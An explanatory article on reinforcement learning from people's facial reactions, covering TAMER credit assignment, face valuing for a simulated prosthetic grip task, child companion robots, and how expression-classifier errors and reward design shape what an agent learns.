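# Learning rewards from people's facial reactions to an agent's behavior

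## How a face can stand in for a reward

In learning from facial reactions, a robot or program, called the agent, adjusts its behavior based on the facial reactions of a person watching it. A camera films the person, software measures their facial movements, and a learning algorithm uses the measurements as evidence of how well the agent is doing. This is a type of interactive reinforcement learning, which trains agents on a live person's judgments instead of a scoring rule that a programmer wrote in advance.

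In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) filmed people watching a robot arm sort aluminum cans into a recycling bin. The reward was +2 for each can in the bin and −1 for any other object. If the arm picks up a wrong object and a person watching frowns, the frown carries some of the information that a −1 would, even though the person hasn't pressed a button or corrected the robot.

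A frown of this kind is implicit feedback, a reaction that carries information about the agent's behavior but was not meant to teach it. Explicit feedback is an evaluation that someone gives on purpose, such as a button press or a rating. The distinction depends on the watcher's intention, regardless of the channel. Someone who smiles at a robot because an experimenter said that smiling trains it is making a posed expression, which is explicit feedback even though it is facial. Cui and colleagues point out that earlier studies had mostly asked for posed expressions.

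Facial reactions are appealing as feedback because pressing buttons takes effort. Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, argue that explicit feedback imposes a mental load, which is hardest on people who are already busy operating something difficult, such as a prosthetic limb. People also stop giving explicit feedback. When Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had nine people train a Tetris program with two keys, most had stopped pressing them by the end of the fifth game. They said they did not think they could improve the program any further, so fatigue is not the whole explanation, but once they stopped, the program had no more feedback to learn from. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, saw a similar decline among museum visitors. People's faces keep reacting after they stop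 pressing keys, without extra effort. However, Cui and colleagues expect that implicit feedback will usually give an agent less information per minute than explicit feedback, and they think it may be harder to interpret.

### Rewards, returns and values

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the agent finds itself in a state s (where the arm is, what lies on the table) and takes an action a. Its policy π is the rule by which it acts, written as a probability for each action in each state:

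π(s, a) = Pr(action a | state s)

The reward is a number that says how good one step of behavior was. It can depend on the state, the action and the state s′ that follows:

r = R(s, a, s′)

An agent that cared only about the next reward would never do anything whose benefit comes later, so the usual goal is the discounted return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

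The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If the arm must reach for the can, grip it and drop it, and only the drop earns a reward, the rewards are 0, 0 and +2. With γ = 0.9, the return from the start is 0.81 × 2 = 1.62. With γ = 0, it is zero, and the agent has no reason to reach for the can.

A value function is a learned prediction of that return. For a given state, it is the average return the agent can expect if it keeps to its policy:

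v(s) = E[G | s, π]

A close relative, q(s, a), gives the expected return after taking action a in state s, which is more convenient for choosing between actions.

A programmer normally supplies the reward function, R. In interactive reinforcement learning, R exists only in the mind of the person watching, and the agent receives occasional, late and sometimes mistaken samples of it.

### TAMER: predicting what the person will say

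Much of the work on faces builds on TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which Knox and Stone designed for feedback given by key presses. When a robot arm moves toward a can, a person watching knows where the movement leads and can approve of it immediately. Because the person has already looked ahead, the agent can treat the feedback as a judgment of what it has just done and set the discount factor γ to 0.

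TAMER therefore learns to predict the person's feedback. In its simple form the prediction is a weighted sum, Ĥ(s, a) = w · f(s, a), where f is a list of numbers describing the situation and the action and w is a list of weights. When feedback h arrives, the algorithm computes the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), and shifts the weights:

w ← w + α × error × f(s, a)

Here α is a small step size. Each update is a gradient descent step on the squared error, so many updates together amount to fitting the weights by least squares. The weights don't change when the trainer gives no feedback, because a silent trainer may be satisfied, distracted or gone.

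The harder part is time. In one of Knox and Stone's tasks, a simulated car that must rock its way up a hill, a new action came about every 150 milliseconds, far too fast for anyone to aim a key press at one of them. TAMER assumes that each press had a single target and divides the credit among the recent steps according to how likely each was to be it. If d(x) is the probability density of a delay of x seconds, a step that lasted from t₂ to t₁ seconds before the press receives

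c = ∫ d(x) dx, taken from t₁ to t₂

and the credits of all the steps add up to 1. The density is zero below 0.2 seconds, on the assumption that nobody responds faster. The update then uses the credit-weighted sum of the steps' descriptions in place of a single f(s, a).

For the car, Knox and Stone spread the delay evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, spread the delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds, and used the credits to weight each step's squared error separately. There is little theory behind such choices, and *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) describes the best distribution as unclear and largely unexplored. A rough guess may be good enough, though. In simulations in *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018), feedback arrived zero, one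 or two steps late with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The algorithm still learned well when it assumed all three delays were equally likely. An agent that added the late feedback to its ordinary reward did no better than one without human feedback.

Finally, the agent chooses greedily, taking the action with the highest predicted feedback. If the trainer keeps punishing a bad action, its predicted feedback falls below that of some alternative, which the agent then tries, so the agent is less likely to get stuck than it may seem.

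In a made-up example, each step lasts one second, and the delay is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.2 and 2.2 seconds, a density of 0.5 per second. The arm reaches, grips a cup and lifts it, and the watcher presses −1 as the lift ends. The lift fills the last second before the press, and 0.8 seconds of it lie inside the delay window, so its credit is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The grip gets 0.5 and the reach 0.1. Each action has its own weight, which serves as the prediction and starts at 0, so the error is −1. With α = 0.5, the weight for the grip falls to 0.5 × (−1) × 0.5 = −0.25.

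On the next attempt, the arm compares −0.25 for the cup with 0 for the can and grips the can. The watcher presses +1 with the same timing. The blended prediction for these three steps was −0.085, so the error is 1.085.

| Action | Credit | Prediction after the −1 | Prediction after the +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.1 (both presses) | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Grip the cup | 0.5 (first press) | −0.25 | −0.25 |
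| Grip the can | 0.5 (second press) | 0.00 | +0.27 |
| Lift | 0.4 (both presses) | −0.20 | +0.02 |

The first press assigned some undeserved blame to reaching and lifting, and the second press nearly cancelled it. The two grips now have different estimated values. Spreading the credit works because steps that didn't cause the feedback occur before both good and bad feedback.

Setting γ to 0 also avoids what Knox and Stone call the "positive circuits" problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, they observed that people tend to give positive reward. An agent that adds up future praise may then do best by going around in circles to collect it, without ever finishing the task.

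Two of TAMER's assumptions fit less well when facial reactions replace key presses. First, people sometimes react before a mistake happens, such as by wincing before the gripper closes, and a delay density that begins at 0.2 seconds assigns none of that reaction to the coming mistake. Second, a camera produces a reading with every frame, not only when the person chooses to give feedback as with a keyboard, so someone has to decide when a neutral face means "fine" and when it means nothing.

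### From a camera image to numbers

Software first finds the face in the image and straightens it. It then usually locates facial landmarks, points such as the corners of the mouth. The toolkit in *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), released in November 2026, offers a set of 68 points in two dimensions and a mesh of 468 in three. Li and colleagues tracked 512 points, removed the effects of head movement and distance from the camera, and kept each point's horizontal and vertical position, which gave 1,024 numbers per frame. Veeriah and colleagues kept only the 23 of 68 points that lie on the eyebrows and mouth.

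Action units are standard codes for facial muscle movements. Unit 12 is the raising of the lip corners, as in a smile, and unit 4 is the lowering of the brows, as in a frown. Software detects whether each unit is active and often rates its strength from 0 to 5. Head pose is the position and rotation of the head. A single pose is not very informative, but changes in pose over time reveal a nod or a shake, so Cui and colleagues subtracted each person's running average pose and fed the frequencies of the remaining movement to their model.

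An expression classifier goes further and gives the whole face one label, typically neutral, happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, anger, disgust or contempt. This loses information and adds errors. Hu, Mathur and colleagues (2025) report in *OpenFace 3.0* that their toolkit correctly labels 60% of the images in AffectNet, a large collection of faces from everyday settings, compared with 65% for the best specialized model in their comparison. Wu and colleagues ran the same toolkit on AffectNet and got 54%. Their own models score 64% there and between 62% and 93% across five collections, so a single accuracy figure is a poor guide to how well a classifier will work with a new camera and a new group of people. Speed is no longer an obstacle, since OpenFace 3.0 takes 38 milliseconds per frame on an ordinary processor, or about 26 frames a second.

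Some of these errors don't affect the agent's training. If anger and disgust both count as −1, confusing them doesn't change the reward. Arakawa and colleagues, who used eight labels, found that their classifier reversed the sign of the reward about 15% of the time. Faint reactions are a harder problem. Cui and colleagues note that many spontaneous expressions involve small muscle movements lasting under half a second, and that the common training datasets contain exaggerated or acted faces.

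### What the agent ends up maximizing

Once a face has been encoded as a list of numbers, a designer can use those numbers in one of three places in the learning problem. The choice determines the agent's objective.

**The face as the reward.** The simplest design converts an expression straight into a number. Arakawa and colleagues scored happiness as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness as −1. An agent that learns from this signal alone maximizes the classifier's verdict on the watcher's face, which matches the watcher's wishes only as long as people smile at success. They also smile from amusement or frustration. If an absurd failure makes the watcher laugh, the agent learns to fail absurdly. Arakawa and colleagues limited the damage by keeping a second source of reward, the maze their agent had to solve. Their agent picks the action with the highest

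α_q Q̂(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a)

where Q̂ predicts the return from the maze and Ĥ the feedback from the face. Both weights start at 1, and α_h shrinks by a factor of 0.9999 at every step, which halves it after about 7,000 steps. The face steers the early exploration, and what the agent maximizes in the end is the reward of the maze.

Veeriah and colleagues made the user's face part of the agent's state and took the reward from a separate button, worth −5 per press. The agent learns a value function that takes the face as input, a method they call face valuing. This function learns which expressions tend to come before a press. Their task has no discounting and no other reward, so the return is −5 times the number of presses still to come in the attempt, and the agent maximizes it by avoiding presses. A smile earns no reward in itself. If a particular user grins just before pressing the button,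 the agent learns that grinning is a bad sign, so no designer has to decide in advance what an expression means. The button cannot be removed altogether, however, because without presses there is nothing for the face to predict.

**The face as evidence.** Cui and colleagues assume that the watcher has a reward function in mind that the agent never observes, and they read the face for clues to it. Their tool is a reaction mapping, a model that turns a stretch of recorded reactions into an estimate of reward. They trained it on people whose pay depended on the agent's score, so that the true rewards were known. The agent keeps a probability for each candidate reward function m and updates it by Bayes' rule, where q is the event and x the reaction to it:

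P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) × P(m)

In a simple case, there are two possible reward functions, equally likely at first. Either the watcher wants cans in the bin, or the watcher wants cups there. The arm grips a cup, the watcher frowns, and the mapping gives a 70% chance that something bad has happened. The probability of "cans" rises from 50% to 70%. A second reaction like it, if independent of the first, raises it to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. The agent then plans for the highest return under the most probable reward function. It gets no reward for making the watcher smile, and it can go on sorting cans after the watcher has left the room. If the mapping is misleading, the agent may settle on the wrong goal and pursue it competently, which is a different kind of harm from misreading a smile when the smile is the reward.

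## Live systems that assign fixed rewards to expressions

Broekens (2007), in *Affect and Learning*, gave each facial expression a fixed reward value and used these values to train a simulated robot that looked for food in a small maze. Designers later applied the same idea to companion robots for children and to a toy car.

### Smiling at a robot in a maze

Broekens's robot received a reward of 10 for reaching the food and no reward from anything else in the maze. It sensed walls, open path and food at only eight points around it. It had to turn left at one place and right at another that looked similar, and if it learned to always turn right, it would walk in circles.

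A webcam tracked nine blue stickers on the watcher's nose, lips, mouth corners and brows. Before training, the watcher made a neutral, a happy and a frightened face, and the program stored each sticker's position relative to the nose. During training, the program matched the watcher's current expression to the closest stored one. Broekens reports that this worked almost perfectly as long as the watcher's head stayed in about the same position. A happy face added a fixed amount to the reward from the maze, a frightened face subtracted the same amount, and a neutral face changed nothing.

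Broekens first trained robots without a watcher, in 200 runs of 200 trips to the food, and compared their average with 15 runs that had a watcher. In one version, a smile was worth 0.5 and the watcher took part from trip 20 to trip 30. In another, a smile was worth 2 and the watcher took part from trip 20 to trip 25. Both times the robot found the food in fewer steps while the watcher was helping, then gradually lost the advantage. The help had not lasted long enough for the value of the food to spread back to the start of the route, and without the smiles the robot's neural networks relearned the old values. In a third version, the robot also learned to predict the watcher's reward in each situation, much as TAMER does. After trip 45 it used this prediction in place of the watcher, and it kept its advantage.

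Broekens writes that two hours of smiling at a screen left a person with "burning eyes and painful facial muscles", so the watcher gave feedback in only one cell of the maze, where the simulation slowed to one action per second. The expressions were posed, and producing them seems to have been at least as tiring as pressing a key.

Broekens calls the improvement significant but gives only averaged learning curves, without a statistical test or the number of people who watched. The experiment also didn't compare rewards from facial expressions with rewards from a button. Broekens concedes that a button would have made no difference to the robot, and that it is unsurprising for the robot to learn faster with an extra reward halfway to the food. The experiment is best read as evidence that a camera can deliver such a reward in real time.

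Adding smiles to the task reward can also bring back the problem of positive circuits. The robot's discount factor was 0.99, so if the watcher smiled at every step, an ordinary learner would value turning on the spot at 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200, far more than the food. Broekens's robot did not have this problem because its learning rule capped the value of an action at the larger of its immediate reward and the value of the situation it led to, so smiles worth 2 each could not add up to more than 2. Broekens introduced the cap so that the value of the food could travel back along a long path, but it also removed any incentive to linger where the watcher was smiling.

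### Robots that respond to children's moods

Broekens used smiles as a means of getting the robot to find food. For a robot that keeps children company, a cheerful child may be part of the goal itself, in which case a reward based on the child's face makes more sense.

Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues, in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (2016), put such a robot in three preschool classrooms for two months. Children aged three to five played a tablet game in which an animated toucan taught them Spanish words. The robot, furry and about the size of a teddy bear, played along as a teammate. A phone beside it ran commercial software that estimated the child's valence (how pleasant the feeling is) from −100 to 100 and engagement from 0 to 100. The reward was a preset mixture of the two:

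r = 0.4 × (valence + 100) / 2 + 0.6 × engagement

These weights determine which child's state gives the robot a higher reward. A child who is frustrated but absorbed, with a valence of −50 and an engagement of 90, produces a reward of 64, while a cheerful but distracted child, with a valence of 60 and an engagement of 30, produces 50. The robot would learn to prefer the first outcome because the designers decided that engagement mattered more.

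After each task in the game, the robot could choose one of six emotional responses, such as excitement, a laugh or a yawn, or do nothing. It kept a table with an estimated value for each response in each of 24 situations, defined by the child's valence and engagement, whether the child had just used the tablet and whether the last answer was right. The initial table made the robot mirror the child's mood. The robot tried random responses 75% of the time in the first session and 25% of the time from the third session on. A comparison group played with a robot that kept the initial table throughout.

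Thirty-four children took part, but Gordon and colleagues compared only 18, nine in each group. They excluded seven who had completed fewer than three sessions and another nine who were still learning English and did not follow the spoken directions. From the first session to the last, average valence rose by 7 points with the adaptive robot and fell by 18 with the fixed one, each with a standard error of 6. The difference between the two changes was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the groups did not differ significantly in either session alone. The rise of 7 is only slightly larger than its standard error, so the firmer finding is that children's mood declined with the fixed robot. Variety alone might keep small children cheerful, and a third group with a robot that responded at random would have helped test this.

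Engagement made up 60% of the reward but hardly changed after the robot's gestures. When Gordon and colleagues compared the ten seconds before and after each gesture, engagement changed significantly only after a long yawn, when it fell. Valence rose after a nod or an interested lean forward and dropped sharply after a display of sadness. The researchers then predicted that personalization would affect only valence, and tested the prediction on the same children. Valence was also part of the reward the robot had been maximizing, and the same software measured it for both purposes. The researchers report that children learned some of the words, especially the most frequent ones, but they don't report whether the adaptive robot taught more words.

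The robot's table kept moving away from its starting point for all nine children and had not settled after seven sessions of a few minutes each. The final tables differed greatly from child to child. Some of this difference may be personalization, as Gordon and colleagues conclude, but random choices over a few short sessions would produce different tables even if the children were identical. The robot also learned almost nothing about responding to unhappy children, because the software never detected a sustained negative mood.

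Leite, Pereira and colleagues (2012) built a robot cat that played chess with children and adapted its empathic responses to each child. According to Li and colleagues, it used a bandit, a learner that chooses repeatedly among a few options and comes to favor those that earn the most reward. The reward was the change in the child's valence from before a response to after it, so a child who is always smiling does not reward everything the robot does. Using the change also cancels out sad children's tendency to cheer up on their own, provided that tendency is the same whichever response the robot picks.

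Li and colleagues describe the test as a preliminary study with 40 children in which the robot's empathy had a positive effect. A robot that reacts to feelings may please children whether or not its bandit has learned anything, so this result is little evidence of learning from faces. In the follow-up, *Empathic Robots for Long-term Interaction* (Leite, Castellano and colleagues, 2014), 16 children played one chess exercise a week for five weeks. They reported in questionnaires and interviews how engaging and supportive they found the robot, but these answers don't measure how well it learned either.

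The chess system estimated the child's valence partly from the child's face and partly from the state of the game. One of the robot's supportive behaviors was to play a bad move on purpose. Because a bad move improves the child's position, it could raise the estimated valence, and so the reward, even if the child's expression didn't change.

In *Emotion and Memory Model for Social Robots*, Ahmad, Gao and colleagues (2021) tested a more recent system of this type in a primary school. A humanoid robot played snakes and ladders with children while teaching them words from an artificial language. At each important event in the game, the robot could be encouraging, competitive or neutral. The reward was an estimate of social engagement based on gaze, speech, facial expressions and gestures.

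Their bandit algorithm, Exp3, gives each of its K options a weight w, which starts at 1. When it picks option i, which had probability p, and receives reward x, it updates that weight alone:

w_i ← w_i × exp(γx / pK)

In this formula, γ is the share of choices made at random, not a discount factor. Dividing by p compensates for some options being tried less often. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three options, γ is 0.3 and the first one chosen earns a reward of 0.5. Its weight rises from 1 to 1.16, and the chance of choosing it again rises from 33.3% to 35.7%. Because a single reaction changes the odds only slightly, misreading one smile does little harm, but the robot needs many reactions from each child.

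Ahmad and colleagues report that children stayed engaged over four sessions and that their spoken responses increased by an average of 11.8% from the first to the last. The school's timetable did not allow for a control group, so they compared the trends with those of an earlier study in which the robot followed fixed rules. Differences between the two groups of children could account for some of the change.

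### Simulated watchers and a toy car

None of these studies could include enough sessions to compare learning algorithms properly. Arakawa and colleagues compared algorithms using simulated watchers, which were programs that gave feedback according to a rule, and used a real face only in a separate demonstration.

Their simulated watcher had four weaknesses they expected in real people. It could only rate steps as good or bad (+1 or −1), it often responded a step or two late, it skipped some steps, and in some experiments it stopped giving feedback after 30 attempts. In the first task, the agent crossed an eight-by-eight maze to a goal five squares away, losing 0.01 per step and gaining 1 at the goal. The simulated watcher approved of any step that reduced the distance to the goal, counted in rows plus columns. In the second task, a taxi had to collect a passenger and then drive to a destination,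 so the right direction changed after the pickup.

Arakawa and colleagues averaged 30 runs, three from each of ten starting conditions, after trimming the extreme results. They compared their algorithm, DQN-TAMER, with one that learned only from the task, one that added the feedback to the task reward, and Deep TAMER, which learned only from feedback. Adding feedback to the reward helped when the feedback was immediate, but not when it was delayed. Rarer feedback slowed every algorithm that used it, Deep TAMER most of all. Once the simulated watcher had left, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the task and did best in both the maze and taxi tasks.

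Although DQN-TAMER halves the weight of the predicted feedback about every 7,000 steps, the feedback stays influential for much longer. In the maze, a wrong step lowers the total reward by about 0.02, because the agent has to take another step to undo it. The predicted feedback for a right step and a wrong step can differ by as much as 2. Ignoring discounting, the feedback can therefore outweigh the task reward until its weight falls to about 0.01, which takes about 46,000 steps. This does no harm if the feedback is correct. But the simulated watcher's rule ignored walls, so it would give negative feedback on a necessary detour, and the agent might keep avoiding that detour for a long time.

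In the demonstration, a person watched a small robot car navigate a physical maze while a neural network classified the person's expressions. Arakawa and colleagues write that the car learned well despite the network's 15% error rate. They don't report the number of participants or a learning curve for the car, and they show the learning process only in a supplementary video. The algorithm also learns from the maze itself, and they don't describe a car learning the same maze without facial feedback, so the car's success doesn't show how much the expressions contributed. The measured advantage of DQN-TAMER comes entirely from simulated watchers, who never gave positive feedback for reasons unrelated to the agent's behavior.

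### What a fixed value takes for granted

All of these rules assume that an expression means the same thing on every face. Broekens's stickers helped adapt the recognition to each person, but each recognized expression still had the same value for everyone. That was reasonable, because the watcher knew that smiling meant reward. People who haven't been told this may smile out of politeness or frown when they concentrate. Some expressions also have no obvious value. Arakawa and colleagues' network could recognize surprise, but they assigned it neither +1 nor −1, presumably because people look surprised by both good and bad events.

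Li and colleagues criticize the preset numbers in Broekens's work and the preset weights in Gordon's for this reason, and prefer to learn the value of an expression from data. The criticism applies less to Gordon's robot because its goal was the child's mood. If a child smiles more, that robot has achieved part of its purpose, whatever made the child smile, whereas a smile is useful to a car in a maze only if it provides information about the route.

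A fixed rule also assumes that the expression is a reaction to the agent. In the preschools, a divider separated each child from the rest of the class, which removed one source of unrelated smiles. But a child might still have smiled at the toucan, and the system would have counted that smile as a reward for the robot's behavior. Cui and colleagues later found that smiles did not correspond to good events among adults who had not been asked to teach.

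### What a recognition error does to learning

Mistakes by the classifier are less damaging than they sound if they are random. Suppose the watcher's true judgment is h, either +1 or −1, and the classifier reverses it with probability e. The average signal is then

(1 − e)h − eh = (1 − 2e)h

With e = 0.15, a good action averages +0.7 and a bad one −0.7. The agent underestimates the size of both rewards but still ranks the actions correctly, and it can make up for the noise with more reactions. The majority of three independent readings is wrong 6% of the time, and the majority of five less than 3% of the time. This is probably why the toy car could tolerate its classifier's errors.

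The calculation fails when errors depend on what the agent is doing. For example, a delicate maneuver might make the watcher concentrate, and the classifier might read the concentrated face as anger 60% of the time and as happiness otherwise. The maneuver would then earn an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, even though the watcher approves of it. If doing nothing leaves the face neutral and earns 0, the agent will learn to do nothing, and more data will only make it more certain. The agent can also learn the wrong behavior when the classifier reads the face correctly but the rule assigns the wrong reward, as with a watcher who laughs at blunders. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether errors are random or depend on the agent's behavior.

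Errors on neutral faces can matter too, because people watching a machine may look neutral much of the time. Suppose the classifier mistakes a resting face for a slight smile, adding an average of 0.1 to the reward at every step. This doesn't affect an agent like TAMER, which only compares the predicted feedback for different actions, because every action gains the same amount. For an agent that adds up future rewards with a discount factor of 0.99, the false smiles would be worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10. In Broekens's maze, without the cap, that would be as much as the food was worth, and the agent would gain by taking its time. If the classifier instead read a resting face as slightly displeased, the agent would hurry to finish, even where it should be careful.

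### Learned alternatives to preset values

One alternative is to learn from examples how people's reactions relate to the reward. *Learning on the Job* (2022) describes a robot that guided visitors around a public museum in Lincoln, England, and learned from a trained model's real-time estimates of their engagement. After a couple of months, visitors saw 22.8% more items per tour than under the robot's initial policy and were 30% more likely to finish the tour. These figures measure what visitors did, so they are better evidence than a rise in the engagement score would have been, but the comparison is with an earlier period, when the visitors may have been different.

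Some recent work on implicit feedback measures the brain instead of the face. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) uses near-infrared light to track blood flow in the front of the brain and finds that the signal can be mapped to an agent's performance. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026) uses recordings of the same kind of signal to train robots. A headset that measures blood flow is much harder to introduce into a home or classroom than a camera.

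In 2007, Broekens had suggested the simpler remedy of letting the agent learn for itself what an expression predicts, as face valuing later did.

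## Face valuing in a simulated prosthetic grip task

A modern prosthetic hand can form several grips, but its wearer may have only a few muscles left for choosing among them. *Between Instruction and Reward* (Pilarski and Sutton, 2012) describes a skilled operator who spent about half of a 20-minute robot-arm task switching between the arm's joints. Veeriah and colleagues wanted the machine to pick a grip itself and learn from the user's face whether the choice was right. In 2016, they tested face valuing on a simplified, on-screen version of this problem. Veeriah's master's thesis, *Beyond Clever Hans* (2017), added a second learning algorithm and five users who were new to the system.

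### The task and the two agents

The screen showed an object and a gripper. The gripper started at a "grip-changing station", the only place where it could change its grip, and had to move ten steps forward to reach the object. A grip was correct if its width matched the object's, though the user made the final judgment. A perfect attempt took 11 steps, one to choose the grip and ten to move.

The user had a single button. In the 2016 experiments, each press gave the agent a reward of −5 and sent the gripper back to the station, and the agent acted every 0.1 seconds. In the thesis, the reward for a press was −1 and the agent acted every 0.3 seconds. The smaller penalty makes little difference to an agent that compares the values of its actions, because all the values shrink by the same factor. The longer step gives the user more time to react, since at 0.1 seconds per step the gripper covers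 the whole distance in one second.

Presses were the only source of reward, so an agent that changed grips forever without provoking a press would score as well as a perfect agent. The agent therefore relied on random exploration and the user's impatience to start moving the gripper.

The face-valuing agent received a webcam image at every step. Software corrected the facial landmarks for their average position and spread, then used tile coding to convert each of the 23 eyebrow and mouth points into on-off inputs. Tile coding lays a grid over the area where a point can be and switches on the square that contains it. Each point had four overlapping grids of ten by ten squares, so slightly different smiles would switch on many of the same squares. This produced 23 × 4 × 100 = 9,200 inputs, of which 92 were on at any moment. A constant input brought the total to 9,201.

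The agent had no other inputs, so it had no direct information about the object, the current grip or the distance to the object. The comparison agent had one input for each possible grip, one for each possible object and a constant, but nothing about the face. With eight grips and eight objects, that made 17 inputs.

### How the agent learns to wait for a smile

Both agents used Sarsa(λ), an algorithm named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, next state, next action. As in TAMER, the prediction is a weighted sum, here w · φ(s, a), where φ lists the inputs for a state and an action. After each step the algorithm computes

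δ = r + γ w · φ(s′, a′) − w · φ(s, a)

e ← γλe + φ(s, a)

w ← w + αδe

The error δ compares the old prediction with the reward just received plus the prediction for the next step. Here γ is 1, so later presses count in full. The eligibility trace e is a list that records recent states and actions, and λ sets how quickly this record fades. The trace lets a single press lower the value of several earlier steps. TAMER also spreads credit over recent steps, but uses an explicit guess about human reaction times to do so.

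A made-up example with two faces (neutral and smiling) and two actions (moving forward and changing grip) shows how waiting can emerge. All values start at 0, α is 0.5, λ is 0, and a press is worth −5.

The agent holds the wrong grip and moves forward while the user's face is neutral. The user presses the button, and the value of moving forward on a neutral face falls to 0.5 × (−5) = −2.5. Back at the station, the agent tries other grips because changing grip now has the higher value. When it reaches the right one, the user smiles. Both actions still have a value of 0 on a smiling face, and the agent happens to change grip again. The smile disappears, and the agent then explores by moving forward. Because this next action has a value of −2.5, the value of changing grip on a smiling face falls to 0.5 × (−2.5) = −1.25. The user presses the button again, which lowers the value of moving forward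 on a neutral face to −3.75.

| User's face | Value of moving forward | Value of changing grip |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −3.75 | 0 |
| Smiling | 0 | −1.25 |

In a hypothetical later episode, a new object appears while the gripper has the second of five grips and the user's face is neutral. The agent switches to the fifth grip, then the first, then the fifth again, but the user's expression doesn't change. When the agent tries the third grip, the user smiles, and the gripper moves forward ten steps and takes the object. The user never presses the button. Veeriah and colleagues observed this behavior in their experiments, where the agent kept switching grips until the user gave what they call a "go ahead" expression.

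The example deliberately has the agent return to the fifth grip, because the agent's inputs don't record which grips it has already tried. If one of five grips is right, picking at random takes five picks on average, whereas working through the grips without repeats would take three. The agent also can't tell whether it is at the station or halfway to the object. With the values in the table, it would turn back if the smile faded on the way, so the user would have to keep smiling until the gripper arrived.

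The only predefined number in face valuing was the penalty for a press. Later accounts often get the method's central idea wrong. The survey *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) describes the face as a source of additional rewards, and Li and colleagues write that the method maps pleasure and displeasure to predefined numbers.

### When the same objects come back

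In their first experiment, Veeriah and colleagues tested every combination of two, four or eight objects with two, four or eight grips. In each of these nine settings, each agent completed 15 episodes, and they averaged the results of five such runs. The user did not know which agent was running.

The face-valuing agent finished sooner in most settings and needed fewer presses in the difficult ones. With only two grips, however, the agent without face input did better. One press is then enough to identify the right grip, because if one is wrong the other must be right. The face-valuing agent first had to learn which of its 9,200 inputs mattered.

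With more objects, the comparison agent had few chances to use what it had learned. Over 15 episodes, each of eight objects appears fewer than twice on average. The way this agent represented the task may also have held it back. It had separate inputs for grips and objects, and none for a particular pairing. In a linear value function, the value of moving forward is then one weight for the grip plus one for the object plus a constant. For two grips and two objects, this implies that

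q(grip 1, object 1) + q(grip 2, object 2) = q(grip 1, object 2) + q(grip 2, object 1)

The left side contains the two correct pairings and the right side contains the two wrong ones. No choice of weights can make moving forward good for both correct pairings and bad for both wrong ones. The agent could partly work around this through the values of its grip-changing actions, which have their own weights. Giving each pairing its own input would have removed the problem, though it would have required 64 inputs in the largest setting. The comparison therefore understates what an agent can learn from a button alone.

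### When every object is new

The second experiment, which Veeriah and colleagues call a key result, used five grips and a new object in every episode. Over 15 episodes, the user pressed the button an average of 137.4 times for the face-valuing agent (about 9 per object) and 623.6 times for the agent without facial input (about 42 per object). These averages come from five runs with a single user.

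In the thesis, Veeriah reports that the face-valuing agent also finished this kind of test significantly faster, with p = 0.0002 in a paired t-test. However small the p-value, repeated sessions with one person can show only that the difference is reliable for that person.

The 2016 user was also far from typical. Veeriah and colleagues describe this person as well trained, and they asked for facial expressions that were simple, repeatable and easy to distinguish. The expressions were therefore posed, which makes them explicit feedback. The user may have made 486 fewer button presses per run, but that count leaves out the effort of signaling approval or disapproval with the face throughout.

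The counts look high for both agents. If exactly one of the five grips fits each object and the user presses once for each wrong attempt, a fixed program that tries the grips in turn would receive two presses per object on average, or 30 in 15 episodes. Picking a grip at random for each attempt would lead to about 60. The face-valuing agent received more than twice as many presses as the random rule would, and the comparison agent ten times as many. Some of the excess may come from presses that lasted several 0.1-second steps, or from a user who also pressed when the agent hesitated.

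The fixed program would always need two presses per object, while a face-valuing agent that has learned to wait for a smile might need almost none. With enough objects, the agent could need fewer presses in total. Fifteen episodes were too few to show this, and Veeriah and colleagues don't give separate press counts for the early and late episodes.

### Why the comparison doesn't isolate the face

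An input that identifies the object is useless when every object is new, because learning that object 7 needs the third grip doesn't help with object 8. Veeriah acknowledges in the thesis that the comparison agent cannot learn the user's preferences in this setting and has to rely on trial and error.

The face-valuing agent did not have this difficulty because it had no information about objects. A smile at a new object gave it the same input as a smile at an old one. The two agents therefore differed both in whether they had access to the face and in whether their inputs went out of date with every episode. The experiment can't show how much of the difference in presses came from each.

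A better control would give both agents the same information about the task but let only one of them see the face. The object's width would be a more useful input than its identity, because an agent could learn which grip suits which width and apply this to new objects.

| Agents to compare | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Grip and object width, with and without the face | Whether the face adds anything to useful task information |
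| Live face and a recording of the same face from another session | Whether the agent uses the user's reactions to its behavior |
| Live face and a second button meaning "yes" | Whether a face is better than any other sign of approval |

The recording matters because it has the same number of inputs and kinds of movement as the live face but is unrelated to what the agent is doing. The "yes" button is needed because the comparison agent's user could only punish, whereas a face-valuing agent gets a positive signal before it moves. That signal is useful whatever part of the body produces it.

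*Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (2019) comes close to testing this last point. It replaces the face with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which a motion sensor read from the rotation of the user's right hand. Any position other than thumbs-up counted as thumbs-down. As in face valuing, the gesture was an input and the reward came from a separate key.

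The study used a physics simulation of a robotic arm, with two object sizes and four grips. It compared three agents that all had the current grip as an input. One also had the object's size, another had the gesture, and the third had no other input. The last two differed only in the gesture input, a kind of control that the face experiments lacked.

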